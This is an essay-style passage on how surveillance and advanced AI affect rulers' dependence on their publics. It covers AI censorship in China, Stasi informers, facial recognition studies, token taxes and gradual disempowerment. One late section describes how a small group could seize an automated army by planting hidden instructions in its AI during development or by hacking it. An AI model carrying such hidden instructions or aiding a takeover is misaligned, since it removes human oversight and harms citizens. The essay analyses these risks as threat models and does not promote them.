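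Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are making monitoring and deletion cheaper. The keyword filters of 2013 could not distinguish a complaint from a call to march, so people had to correct their mistakes. Language models can classify posts by their meaning. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI now does much of the online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship tools to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own sites. But the paper's review of more than 100 job advertisements for censors found that companies still wanted people for their cultural and political judgement.

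In early 2025, a researcher found a large collection of articles on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Each came with instructions for a language model to sort it into one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". The top priorities were military matters, social developments and current affairs. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the news site TechCrunch counted 133,000 examples of sensitive content, on subjects including corruption and labour disputes. China Media Project could not establish who built the system or exactly what it was for. Sorting posts by subject is equally useful for deleting them and for finding out what people are angry about.

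AI also lets the government monitor people whose languages few censors can read. Ryan and colleagues describe state-backed projects to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the purpose. Chatbots must also follow the rules on speech. Under a national standard issued in 2025, companies must test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

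China has so far tightened its limits on online speech, even though these tools make it easier to separate complaint from protest, which by itself should have made the internet freer. Better monitoring lets a government tolerate more criticism, but it also makes criticism easier to remove, and China's leaders have lately preferred to remove it.

That choice may leave them less well informed. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a language model trained on censored text may be less likely to reflect forbidden views. An official who asks such a model what the public thinks could get mostly the views that censors left online.

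## Surveillance by informants and by cameras in East Germany and China

A government can't learn where people go or whom they meet just by reading their posts. For that, rulers long had to pay agents to follow people or persuade friends to inform on them. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, built one of the densest networks of informers in history. China now does much of this surveillance with identity checks, cameras and facial recognition software.

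### How many people it takes to watch a country

At its peak, the Stasi had more than 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers, according to *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023). East Germany had about 16 million people, or roughly 180 for every employee and 95 for every informer. Informers kept their ordinary jobs, but officers had to recruit them, meet them and read their reports.

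Prices in a planned economy are a poor guide to real costs, so the number of people involved is a better measure of what East Germany's surveillance required. At the same rates per head of population, China would need almost 8 million employees and 15 million informers. The employees alone would outnumber the 7.2 million government staff that China counted in 2015.

China had 350 million surveillance cameras in 2018, or one for every four people. It now has over 600 million, according to *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. Cameras can't completely replace informers, because they record who walked down a street but not what a colleague said at dinner. China also still uses people to watch people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a merger of digital technology with neighbourhood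 organisations. Cameras clearly save a lot of labour, but nobody can put a single figure on how much.

### What informers did to trust and income

The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or rebellious, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing counties on either side of district borders. A separate Stasi office was responsible for each district, and some offices recruited far more informers than others. District authorities otherwise carried out orders from East Berlin and could not make laws. The government had also drawn the borders hastily in 1952, so neighbouring counties in different districts should have been fairly similar apart from the number of informers.

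The researchers also predicted each county's density of informers from the average density in the rest of its district. This removes the influence of anything specific to that county, such as a factory with a history of strikes.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, estimate what happened after German reunification in counties where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher, which is a little over a third of the average:

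- People's trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower.
- Their income was €84 a month lower.
- They spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

People in these counties were also less likely to be self-employed or interested in politics. Trust fell before incomes did, and lower educational attainment seems to explain much of the economic loss. A still earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), also found fewer patents per head and larger population losses.

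The comparison would be less reliable if district officials had differed in other ways that mattered, despite their lack of formal power. It also measures the effect of having more informers rather than fewer, so it can't measure how much the Stasi as a whole harmed the country. But the losses it finds lasted long after the government that caused them had gone, so East Germany's leaders had little reason to count them against surveillance.

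### Whether cameras do the same damage

Xu tested this in 2019 with 539 students at two Chinese universities. The students imagined that their university had moved them to a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in price, and that some students were planning a complaint to the Ministry of Education. Some read that the university used student informers, others that it monitored students electronically, and a third group that it didn't know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this:

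| | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students | Down 23% | Down 10% |
| Approval of the university | Down 26% | No clear change |
| Share of students expected to join (average 44%) | Down 18 percentage points | Down 16 percentage points |

Both kinds of surveillance discouraged protest mainly by making students expect fewer others to join. Digital surveillance damaged trust less than informers did, and it hardly hurt the university's standing. However, the description of the informers mentioned betrayal and personal rewards, which makes the larger fall in trust with informers less surprising.

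Xu also used a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the government sharply increased online surveillance. People interviewed afterwards were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government, but they trusted one another as much as before.

People may accept digital surveillance partly because they see little of it. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka note that governments largely conceal it, and examine how people react emotionally when they learn more. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) report two experiments with over 2,000 people. They argue that reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether people realise that the government intends to control them.

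### Technology stolen from the West

The Stasi also spied abroad, which probably made East Germany richer. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* describes a Stasi database of 189,725 pieces of information supplied by foreign sources between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to study how far East German industries caught up with West German ones. They estimate that without industrial spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War.

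ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, reports from an earlier version of the study that West German productivity was then 3.6 times East Germany's. At that ratio, East Germany was at about 28 percent of the West German level, and would have been at about 24 percent without spying. The earlier version also put the gain in electronics at 41 percent and the return on the programme at more than 500 to 1. The return was high partly because West German companies had paid for the research.

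Stolen designs were thus a partial substitute for research at home, and for the freedom that might have made it more productive. It is harder to tell whether they led East German laboratories to do less research of their own, since engineers can also build on a stolen design. The gains came mostly from a few valuable pieces of information, and were largest in industries already close to the West German level. A country can steal only what others have invented, and after two decades of theft East Germany was still far behind.

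Zatlin argues in *Out of Sight* that the Stasi was also better at collecting information than at understanding it, citing the considerable time and resources it wasted on Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable industrial spies.

### Why the Stasi did not prevent 1989

In June 1953, strikes and demonstrations spread across East Germany. Between 1949 and 1961, about 2.7 million people left, around a fifth of the population. The Berlin Wall then cut departures to about 0.1 percent of the population a year, so most people could no longer escape the government. Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, credits the Stasi's monitoring with keeping dissent from taking root for decades.

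Informers are most useful against known opponents and small groups. In 1989, the East German government faced huge numbers of people who had previously given informers little to report. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. In Leipzig, weekly demonstrations grew until about 70,000 people marched on 9 October. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but nobody ordered them to fire, and the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

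Informers could report who disliked the government, but not how many people would march once they saw others marching. If Kuran is right, the marchers may not have known this themselves. Informers may even have made protests more likely, since research cited by Xu found that this kind of surveillance can provoke them. Knowing more about the crowds could not help leaders who were unwilling to shoot at them and had lost their foreign protector.

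### Arrests in place of public benefits

A government that can't tell who might organise a protest can try to keep everyone else content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that rulers therefore spend money on co-optation, such as welfare that everyone can use, to keep moderates from joining the radicals. Surveillance lets rulers find the radicals and arrest them instead.

In a hypothetical county, 100 people would organise protests if they could. Public services good enough to keep everyone else at home cost 10 million yuan a year, and each arrest costs 20,000. If only one suspect in 20 is an organiser, police must arrest 2,000 people to catch all 100, which costs 40 million. If surveillance raises the share to one in two, they need only 200 arrests, costing 4 million. Arrests become cheaper than services once more than one suspect in five is an organiser. Early rulers who could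 judge growing conditions accurately had a similar reason to rely less on bonuses and more on threats.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system that China's central government approved in 2001. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Places completed each phase at different times, so Xu could compare how those places changed.

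| | Databases and identity checks | Street cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Places with the system | 40 prefectures that finished by 2005 | About 660 pilot counties, in three waves from 2008 to 2012 |
| Compared with | About 280 prefectures that finished later | Other counties |
| Repression | Security spending 3.6 to 11.6% higher | About 0.1 more political prisoners per county a year, when the average was 0.13 |
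| Public benefits | Less growth in welfare and farm spending, no clear change for education | 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected and lower crop output, no clear change for schools |

Spending on benefits still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase cannot fully explain it.

The findings on repression are stronger than those on benefits. Places with and without each system followed similar trends before it was introduced, and the result for prisoners remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were most common. But crop output is a poor measure of what a government gives its people, since farming might also shrink in counties that are urbanising quickly. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete. By 2017, pilot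 counties no longer held more political prisoners than others, possibly because police had already arrested most of the people they wanted or because dissidents had learned to hide.

The Golden Shield seems to have given local governments less reason to satisfy the public, rather than helping them correct their mistakes, as better information can. In the summary condition given earlier, this raises S, the value of substitutes, and lowers T, the expected loss from revolt.

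### Facial recognition and later protests

Street cameras are of limited use if nobody can search the footage. In the 2010s, Chinese police began buying software that could match faces to names. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined nearly three million government purchase records from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

Local police in China bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks instead of on patrol.

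Unrest leads police to buy the software, so places with more of the software also tend to have more unrest, and a simple comparison would make it look useless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather, which affects whether people protest, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. If the software works, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest in places that have already bought a lot of it than in places that have not.

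One standard deviation more software reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so a spell that would otherwise have brought four extra incidents brought three. Where police had bought both software and cameras, the reduction was about half or more. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

The basic estimate for software alone has borderline statistical significance, but the evidence is stronger after adjusting for population. The reports of unrest come from news articles, which censors can influence, but the results were similar for more and less sensitive types of events. Police who buy this software may also change their methods in other ways. The contrast with software bought by hospitals and schools makes it unlikely that the result arose simply because places with more modern governments were calmer.

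### Innovation by the firms that supplied the police

Economists have often argued that repression holds back growth because inventors won't invest much if a ruler might seize their companies, and because rulers may fear that new technology will strengthen their opponents. Shultz used similar reasoning to predict that closed societies would have to open or fall behind.

Beraja and colleagues found one case where a government's spending on control encouraged innovation. They followed facial-recognition firms that won their first government contract from police in a place with recent unrest. Two years later, the firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers such as shops. Firms that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest gained less,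 so the benefit did not come only from having a government customer or political connections.

This is probably because police contracts provide data as well as money. In 2018, for instance, a police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Firms can use data on so many faces to improve products they sell elsewhere. Winning a police contract also roughly tripled a firm's chance of starting to export, although only about 1 percent of such firms exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

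This could create a cycle in which spending on repression funds better technology, which makes repression cheaper. The government would then have one less economic reason to allow more freedom. It would also avoid some of the harm that informers caused in East Germany, because cameras don't require people to betray their friends.

The finding, however, covers only one industry and is based on the number of software products, not on economic growth. Beraja and colleagues found no harm to other facial-recognition firms, but could not tell whether the industry drew engineers away from other work. They do not claim that China owes its political stability or its strength in AI mainly to this cycle. Governments can also support innovation without repressing anyone, as the American defence research agency DARPA did with the internet. So the study shows that repression does not always reduce innovation,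 but repression may still reduce growth overall.

### Limits of the older systems and what has changed

Steven Feldstein, who interviewed security officials around the world, told Olvera that agencies often overstate what their surveillance systems can do, and that different security forces often fail to share data. A city can have thousands of cameras and still be unable to follow one person across it. Exaggerated claims can deter protest as long as people believe them, but the effect may fade if people find that nothing happens to those who break the rules.

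Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their view of the risks.

People also kept protesting. The 9,267 incidents took place while police were buying this software, and the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022 broke out in some of the world's most heavily watched cities. Cameras didn't prevent the crowds from forming, though they may have helped identify participants afterwards.

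These findings concern systems from before about 2020, which could match a face or a number plate but could recognize little of what people were doing. The Schneier on Security essay argues that AI can now examine the contents of messages and answer complicated questions about a person's movements, which used to require human analysts. This could remove one of the main limits on older surveillance, though it won't make rival agencies share their data. Beraja and colleagues measured the older systems' effect on protest, but no study has yet done so for the newer ones.

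### Exports and use in democracies

By 2019, 56 of 176 countries were using AI for public surveillance, according to an index that Olvera cites. China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI and sells it disproportionately to autocracies, but it does not do so with other advanced technologies such as wind turbines. The United States also sells surveillance AI to less free countries, but its exports are not skewed toward them as China's are. More than 70 percent of the "safe city" agreements that the Chinese company Huawei made between 2009 and 2018 involved countries that the advocacy group Freedom House rated partly free or not free.

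A poor government can import such a system without being able to make it, much as nineteenth-century rulers imported artillery. Beraja told Olvera that autocracies "may end up looking less violent because they have better technology" for stopping unrest early. If so, a fall in shootings and mass arrests may be poor evidence that a country is becoming freer.

The effects of importing surveillance AI seem to depend on a country's existing institutions. Mature democracies that imported it did not become less democratic, while weak ones did, whether they bought it from China or the United States. The available data can't show whether the technology helped leaders weaken democracy or whether leaders who were already weakening it wanted the technology.

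Mature democracies may not stay as safe as that record suggests. According to the Schneier on Security essay, the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, journalists, legal observers and protesters. Voters and courts can still restrict such tools, and the essay calls for bans on facial recognition and limits on how long agencies keep data. But people who fear that cameras will identify them at a protest may be less willing to campaign for such restrictions.

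### Laws that nobody can break

The essay also considers what happens to laws when a government can catch everyone who breaks them, while most discussions of surveillance focus on the government's opponents. Its examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were once illegal and which many people considered immoral. Some people broke the law anyway, and others gradually saw that the harm they had expected did not follow, so opinion changed before the law did. If police had caught every offender immediately, far fewer people would have had the chance to change their minds.

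Governments can learn from lawbreakers too. In 1978, farmers in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly and illegally divided their collective's land among households. Their harvest rose sharply, and within a few years the government had adopted household farming across the country. Officials with perfect surveillance might have stopped this experiment, or Guangxi's first elected village committees, before anyone could see the results.

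A government would find this loss hard to notice. An experiment that nobody dared to try leaves no record, unlike a famine, which leaves bodies and empty granaries even if officials hide them for a while. The statistics show only that more people are obeying the law. The summary condition includes V, the value of an informed and empowered public. V covers discoveries like Xiaogang's, but a ruler can hardly count those that never happened.

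Societies can also find out that a law is wrong by running official trials of a different one, or by watching a neighbouring country that has one. Strict enforcement might even get a bad law repealed sooner, because everyone it hurts would feel it at once. This is most likely where those people can vote or complain safely. Most lawbreaking teaches nobody anything, and victims of theft or violence would gain from better enforcement. The argument is therefore strongest for conduct that harms nobody else, under a government that punishes people for questioning the law as well as for breaking it.

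## Advanced AI and the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Cameras and facial recognition let a government watch the public with fewer staff. But it still needs people to earn the wages it taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most paid work, including most government, police and military work, could end that need.

AI cannot yet do all the work that governments need people for, but it is improving fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the longest task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put this at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involved software, so the results are a poor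 guide to how well AI could do work that also requires a capable body, such as nursing, plumbing or defending a trench.

### Lost incentives, lost bargaining power and coups

People who expect advanced AI to weaken the public disagree about how it would happen. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people. Both spend money on people partly because they get it back in taxes and profits. If their income came from AI, they would no longer get a return on schools, salaries or fair courts, and Drago and Laine expect them to stop paying for these. Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which live off income from resources such as oil, but expect AI to have a stronger effect. Oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries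 because they know the oil may run out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose bargaining power and influence as institutions stop depending on them, even if no AI seizes power and nobody intends it. For example, a ministry might replace some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper and faster, and the next strike would then disrupt it a little less. Elections may continue, but if ministers rely on AI to suggest, write and interpret laws, voting a minister out may not change much.

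A coup could take away people's say in government within days, while wages were still high and schools still open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies would make coups more likely, and refers readers to work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

Von Knebel adds that AI might make the rich fear democracy more. If most people live on benefits and a few live on the returns from AI, voters have a lot to gain by taxing the few. The few will then fight harder against redistribution, and if they win, incomes become even more unequal and both sides have more at stake. Twentieth-century industrialists had a milder conflict with voters because they also benefited from tax-funded schools.

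Advanced AI could therefore shift every term in the summary condition given earlier against the public, whereas oil and cameras each shifted only some of them. A ruler would gain less from the public (V), lose more to it (R), have better (S) and cheaper (c) substitutes for it, and be less threatened by revolt (T).

### Workers

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines could not do. For example, people still had to decide which sums to do on a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could learn to do both the calculations and the work of choosing them. Companies can also copy AI, run it day and night, and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human staff. Companies that prefer to employ people may therefore lose business to those that use AI.

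Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, thinks the evidence points as much to a rearrangement of jobs as to mass displacement. The machines of the industrial revolution could do much of the work people did then, and people still found other work. But those machines couldn't also do the new jobs, so they are an imperfect guide to AI that could.

Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for instance. Drago and Laine reply that someone must still pay the teacher. Parents without wages could not afford one, and a government with no use for skilled workers would have less reason to provide one.

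Wages might rise for some time before they fall. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the EU economy if machines' share of tasks grew by 5 percentage points in private industry and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent and wages rise, because production becomes cheaper and firms compete for the same number of workers. This assumes that investors can supply as many machines as firms want. If the stock of machines is fixed, wages fall. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also grow at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. On that path, anyone who used wages to judge whether the economy still needed people would see no sign of a problem until very late.

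### Taxpayers

In 2023, EU governments taxed income from work at an average of 37.0 percent and income from capital at 19.6 percent, according to Bastani and colleagues. Employees' pay made up 51.9 percent of the value that EU economies produced. Taxes on work therefore came to about 19 percent of that value and taxes on capital to about 9 percent, so work supplied two thirds of the revenue from these two sources. Adding consumption taxes as the model counts them lowers work's share to about 43 percent, which is probably too low because the model treats investment as if it were taxed consumption.

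Labour's share of income in the United States has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Suppose that a country with this share produces 100 units of income and taxes it at the EU rates, and that advanced AI then cuts labour's share to 10 percent:

| | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 10%, same tax rates | Labour's share 10%, capital taxed at 29.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from work | 22.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
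| Tax from capital | 7.8 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| Total | 30.0 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Work's share of the total | 74% | 17% | 12% |

At unchanged rates, the government loses 29 percent of this revenue. It could make up the loss if the economy grew by 41 percent, which seems modest for a technology that can do most work. It could also raise the tax on capital to 29.3 percent, still well below the rate on work. So the money may not be hard to replace, but far less of it would come from workers. Providing less revenue would not by itself make workers dispensable. Power station staff, for example, earn a tiny part of a country's income but can cut off its electricity by going on strike.

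Taxing AI profits may be harder than the example suggests, because companies can move ownership of software to countries with low taxes. Von Knebel points out that owners who can easily move their capital have less to fear from voters, since no government can tax them very heavily. If the valuable part of AI turns out to be data centres, which are hard to move, governments could tax them more easily, but the owners would have more reason to oppose democracy.

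The early effects of automation on public budgets look much milder. In the model by Bastani and colleagues, output grows by 12 percent, and the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy if public services expand by the 11.3 percent that people want. If the government let services grow by only 7.3 percent, the deficit would not rise. If it froze them, the deficit would shrink by about 1.5 percent of the economy. For some years, then, the main effect may be ordinary arguments about how much to spend on services such as hospitals and schools.

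The link between paying tax and having a say may also be weaker than these accounts assume. In 2012, the US presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax, but they had not lost the right to vote by not paying. However, the country still depended on taxpayers, and most of these people had paid income tax before or would later. There are few examples of countries where hardly anyone pays tax, and the evidence from oil states more clearly suggests that oil revenue keeps autocrats in power than that it undermines established democracies.

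*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for the change in where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022. If governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as some now rely on oil, the incentives that Drago and Laine describe would be taking hold. Revenue data would not show whether officials had stopped listening to everyone else.

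### Pupils

Today AI makes some educated people more valuable. Von Knebel notes that a shortage of talent still holds back AI development and that Chinese companies have recruited engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. But a country can compete for a few thousand engineers without educating everyone else, and AI is learning to do technical work such as designing chips.

People may stop investing in skills that AI cannot yet replace. A student who expects machines to take over translation within ten years has little reason to spend five years learning it, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be self-reinforcing, because money that would have gone into training people goes into AI, which then replaces them sooner.

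The history of schooling gives some reason to doubt that governments would close schools. If Paglayan is right, many governments built primary schools to teach obedience, before their economies needed many skilled workers. Advanced AI would not remove that motive, although better surveillance might be a cheaper way to keep order. Parents also want somewhere safe for their children to go. So schools might stay open but teach less of what helps pupils earn a living or judge their government.

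Rulers might keep paying for other services for similar reasons. Von Knebel suggests that elites could provide basic services to keep people content, as Gulf rulers do, and that such autocracies might be the most stable because they would have some popular support. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, citing research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that rulers in most Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. If AI could detect nearly every threat and drones could defeat any uprising, rulers would lose that reason to be generous and could withdraw these benefits.

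### Soldiers

Generals have strong reasons to replace soldiers with machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that countries in an arms race will conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster, does not tire and may be cheaper. Elected governments also want to avoid casualties. Von Knebel doubts that drones will replace all military staff soon, but expects governments to need fewer staff because of them. If governments once gave men the vote partly to get willing soldiers, they would no longer have that reason to do so.

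In the war in Ukraine, drones changed what soldiers did much more than they reduced the need for them. Drones made it very dangerous to gather troops or vehicles near the front, yet both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024, when it was already using drones on a huge scale. Most of those drones needed a human pilot, and infantry still had to hold the ground.

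An online essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, argues that this may not last. A state with enough automated weapons could fight well even if its people disliked it, and robots would obey orders that soldiers might refuse. One reader replied that much depends on who operates the weapons, because democracy does best when an army relies on soldiers skilled and prosperous enough to make demands, as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens were. A young engineer flying a drone could have similar influence, but if an AI flew the drones, only the few people who built and controlled it would.

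Another reader objected that a force can win battles and still fail to hold territory. Hostile residents can sabotage mines, power lines and railways, and this reader thought no practical number of robots could stop them unless the government was willing to kill or expel them. Government forces therefore need most people to accept their authority. Without that acceptance, a conqueror gets little out of a modern economy.

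Others in the debate replied that a government might need only raw materials and robots, not a working population. Some recent wars have also aimed to destroy an enemy's weapons and factories, which does not require occupying the country. The objection they were answering is strong today because modern economies depend on people's cooperation, but advanced AI would change that. Residents could still sabotage the machines, though how much this protected them would depend largely on how brutal their government was prepared to be.

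New weapons might strengthen some opponents of governments instead. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. That could make rulers more cautious, but the weapons could also be used against everyone else.

### Officials and police

Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this reliance restrains a government: it can't do too much harm to the communities its forces come from, and individual officers can refuse an order. An automated force would weaken both restraints.

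AI officials that worked as intended would not take bribes, build their own followings or hide their failures from the ruler. A government might automate its offices for good reasons, such as reducing corruption, and later find that nobody in them could object to an illegal instruction.

Plotting a coup is dangerous partly because it takes so many people. Any officer who hears about the plan might report it, and any unit might refuse to take part. Whoever controlled an automated army would need far fewer accomplices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to get that control. An insider could give the systems hidden instructions while building them, or attackers could hack them. A leader already in office could use the army to stay in power, which is known as a self-coup. A foreign enemy that hacked the army would gain its weapons as well as disabling its defences.

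Obedient machines could also protect a constitution. Engineers could design military AI to refuse unlawful orders or to require approval from a court or legislature as well as the president. If the design worked, the AI might follow the rules more reliably than human officers, who have taken part in many coups. Voters' legal authority over the army would then give them more actual control than it does now.

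But somebody has to write those instructions and control every later update, and checking what software will do is much harder than inspecting a tank. This is a problem for commanders too, because an AI army that does not work as intended could endanger them. The legislature would need to impose these safeguards before the army was automated, while it could still count on soldiers' support in a dispute with the president. Even an AI army that always obeyed the law would not help if a ruler first got control of the lawmakers.

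### Whether voters can act in time

People in democracies could use their legal power over AI before their bargaining power disappears. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Leicht observes that the US government could tax the leading AI companies, take them over or stop automation by law. He expects the companies and moderate politicians to offer voters concessions to avoid such measures.

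Legal power can also long outlast its holders' ability to enforce it themselves. Shareholders control factories they could never defend by force, because courts and police uphold their claims and nearly everyone expects this to continue. Voters' claims on an automated economy might last in the same way.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is less confident. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he compared future citizens to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings also kept their titles while losing nearly all their power. However, the aristocrats lost their influence over generations and mostly kept their estates, so the comparison is better support for the fear that citizens will become irrelevant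 than that they will become destitute.

Institutions may change more slowly than AI does, which would give voters more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt.

*The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that cultures and governments resist change but predicts that incentives will win in the long run. Its example is ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later let states arm much larger armies, and power became less concentrated. But such changes took centuries, so they can't show whether a democracy would give way to incentives in twenty years.

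Once decline begins, the time to act may be short. Von Knebel cites a study that found that economic development makes democracies less likely to start becoming autocratic but does not help them recover once they have. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided breaking down.

### Competition between governments

Competition, which once favoured states with free and educated publics, could now favour those that manage without them. A government that kept people in charge of its factories, offices and weapons might fall behind one that put AI in charge. Duvenaud expects this pressure to limit every political party in the same way. Politicians elected on a promise to protect jobs and human oversight would find that they could not keep it without weakening the country.

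He also expects governments to restrict protest. They can tolerate people blocking roads today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing but free time, and AI to help them organise, he thinks a government that allowed as much disruption as governments do today would collapse. It would also no longer need people to move around freely in order to work. He thinks people would lose their rights because they could cause more disruption and would be less useful in other ways.

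Competition probably leaves governments more choice than this suggests. Small countries with generous welfare states survive today beside much stronger neighbours. If AI made economies many times larger, feeding and housing everyone would take only a small part of their output. Duvenaud agrees that keeping people alive may be very cheap and says he has no decisive argument that they would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth. He worries more about a later stage, when the machine economy has grown so large that people have to compete with it for scarce land or energy.

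Most countries would face a more immediate problem, because they have no leading AI companies to tax. Leicht argues that American voters are among the best protected in the world, since their own government has authority over the companies. When Anthropic began the limited release of a powerful model in spring 2026, its first list of users included no firm or government outside the United States. The budget model by Bastani and colleagues supports part of his argument. In it, automation strains public finances when foreigners own the new machines, even if the government freezes services, because much of the profit leaves the country before the government can tax it. Voters in such a country could have good elections and still have no control over the companies that automated their jobs.

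### Token taxes, shares in AI and keeping people in charge

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage tax on these sales. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too.

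AI companies might report too few tokens, so the cloud companies that run their models would check the reported count. If those checks failed, the government would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the model itself. These measures would not work for people who run models on their own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research. Countries with powerful AI industries might also block the tax.

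The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a business that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on that use. Other proposals, often called robot taxes, more directly target the choice between a worker and a machine. For example, a government could charge firms that automate and lay people off, or cut the taxes that make employing people expensive. Irwin and colleagues think a tax on automation would be harder to audit and more likely to slow innovation.

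A token tax would replace lost income but would hardly make a government depend on its people again. It would give the government some interest in people having money to spend on AI. But if it paid someone $100 in benefits and they spent it all on AI services taxed at 10 percent, the government would get back only about $9. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can even weaken people's position, because a government that provides most people's income gains power over them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens' needs.

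State payments could also set people against one another. When people earn their own living, one person's success usually does others little harm. Duvenaud argues that if everyone lives on a fixed public budget, each group has a reason to say that others deserve less, and the government has to decide whose way of life to support. He accepts that people could also campaign together for a larger budget.

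Another option is to give people shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that owns them. An owner has a stronger legal claim than someone who receives benefits, since a government can cut a benefit in its next budget but would have to confiscate a share. Shares can also carry votes, which would give people some control over the companies as well as income. But owners would still rely on courts and police to protect their property, and a government that no longer needed its people might eventually stop protecting it.

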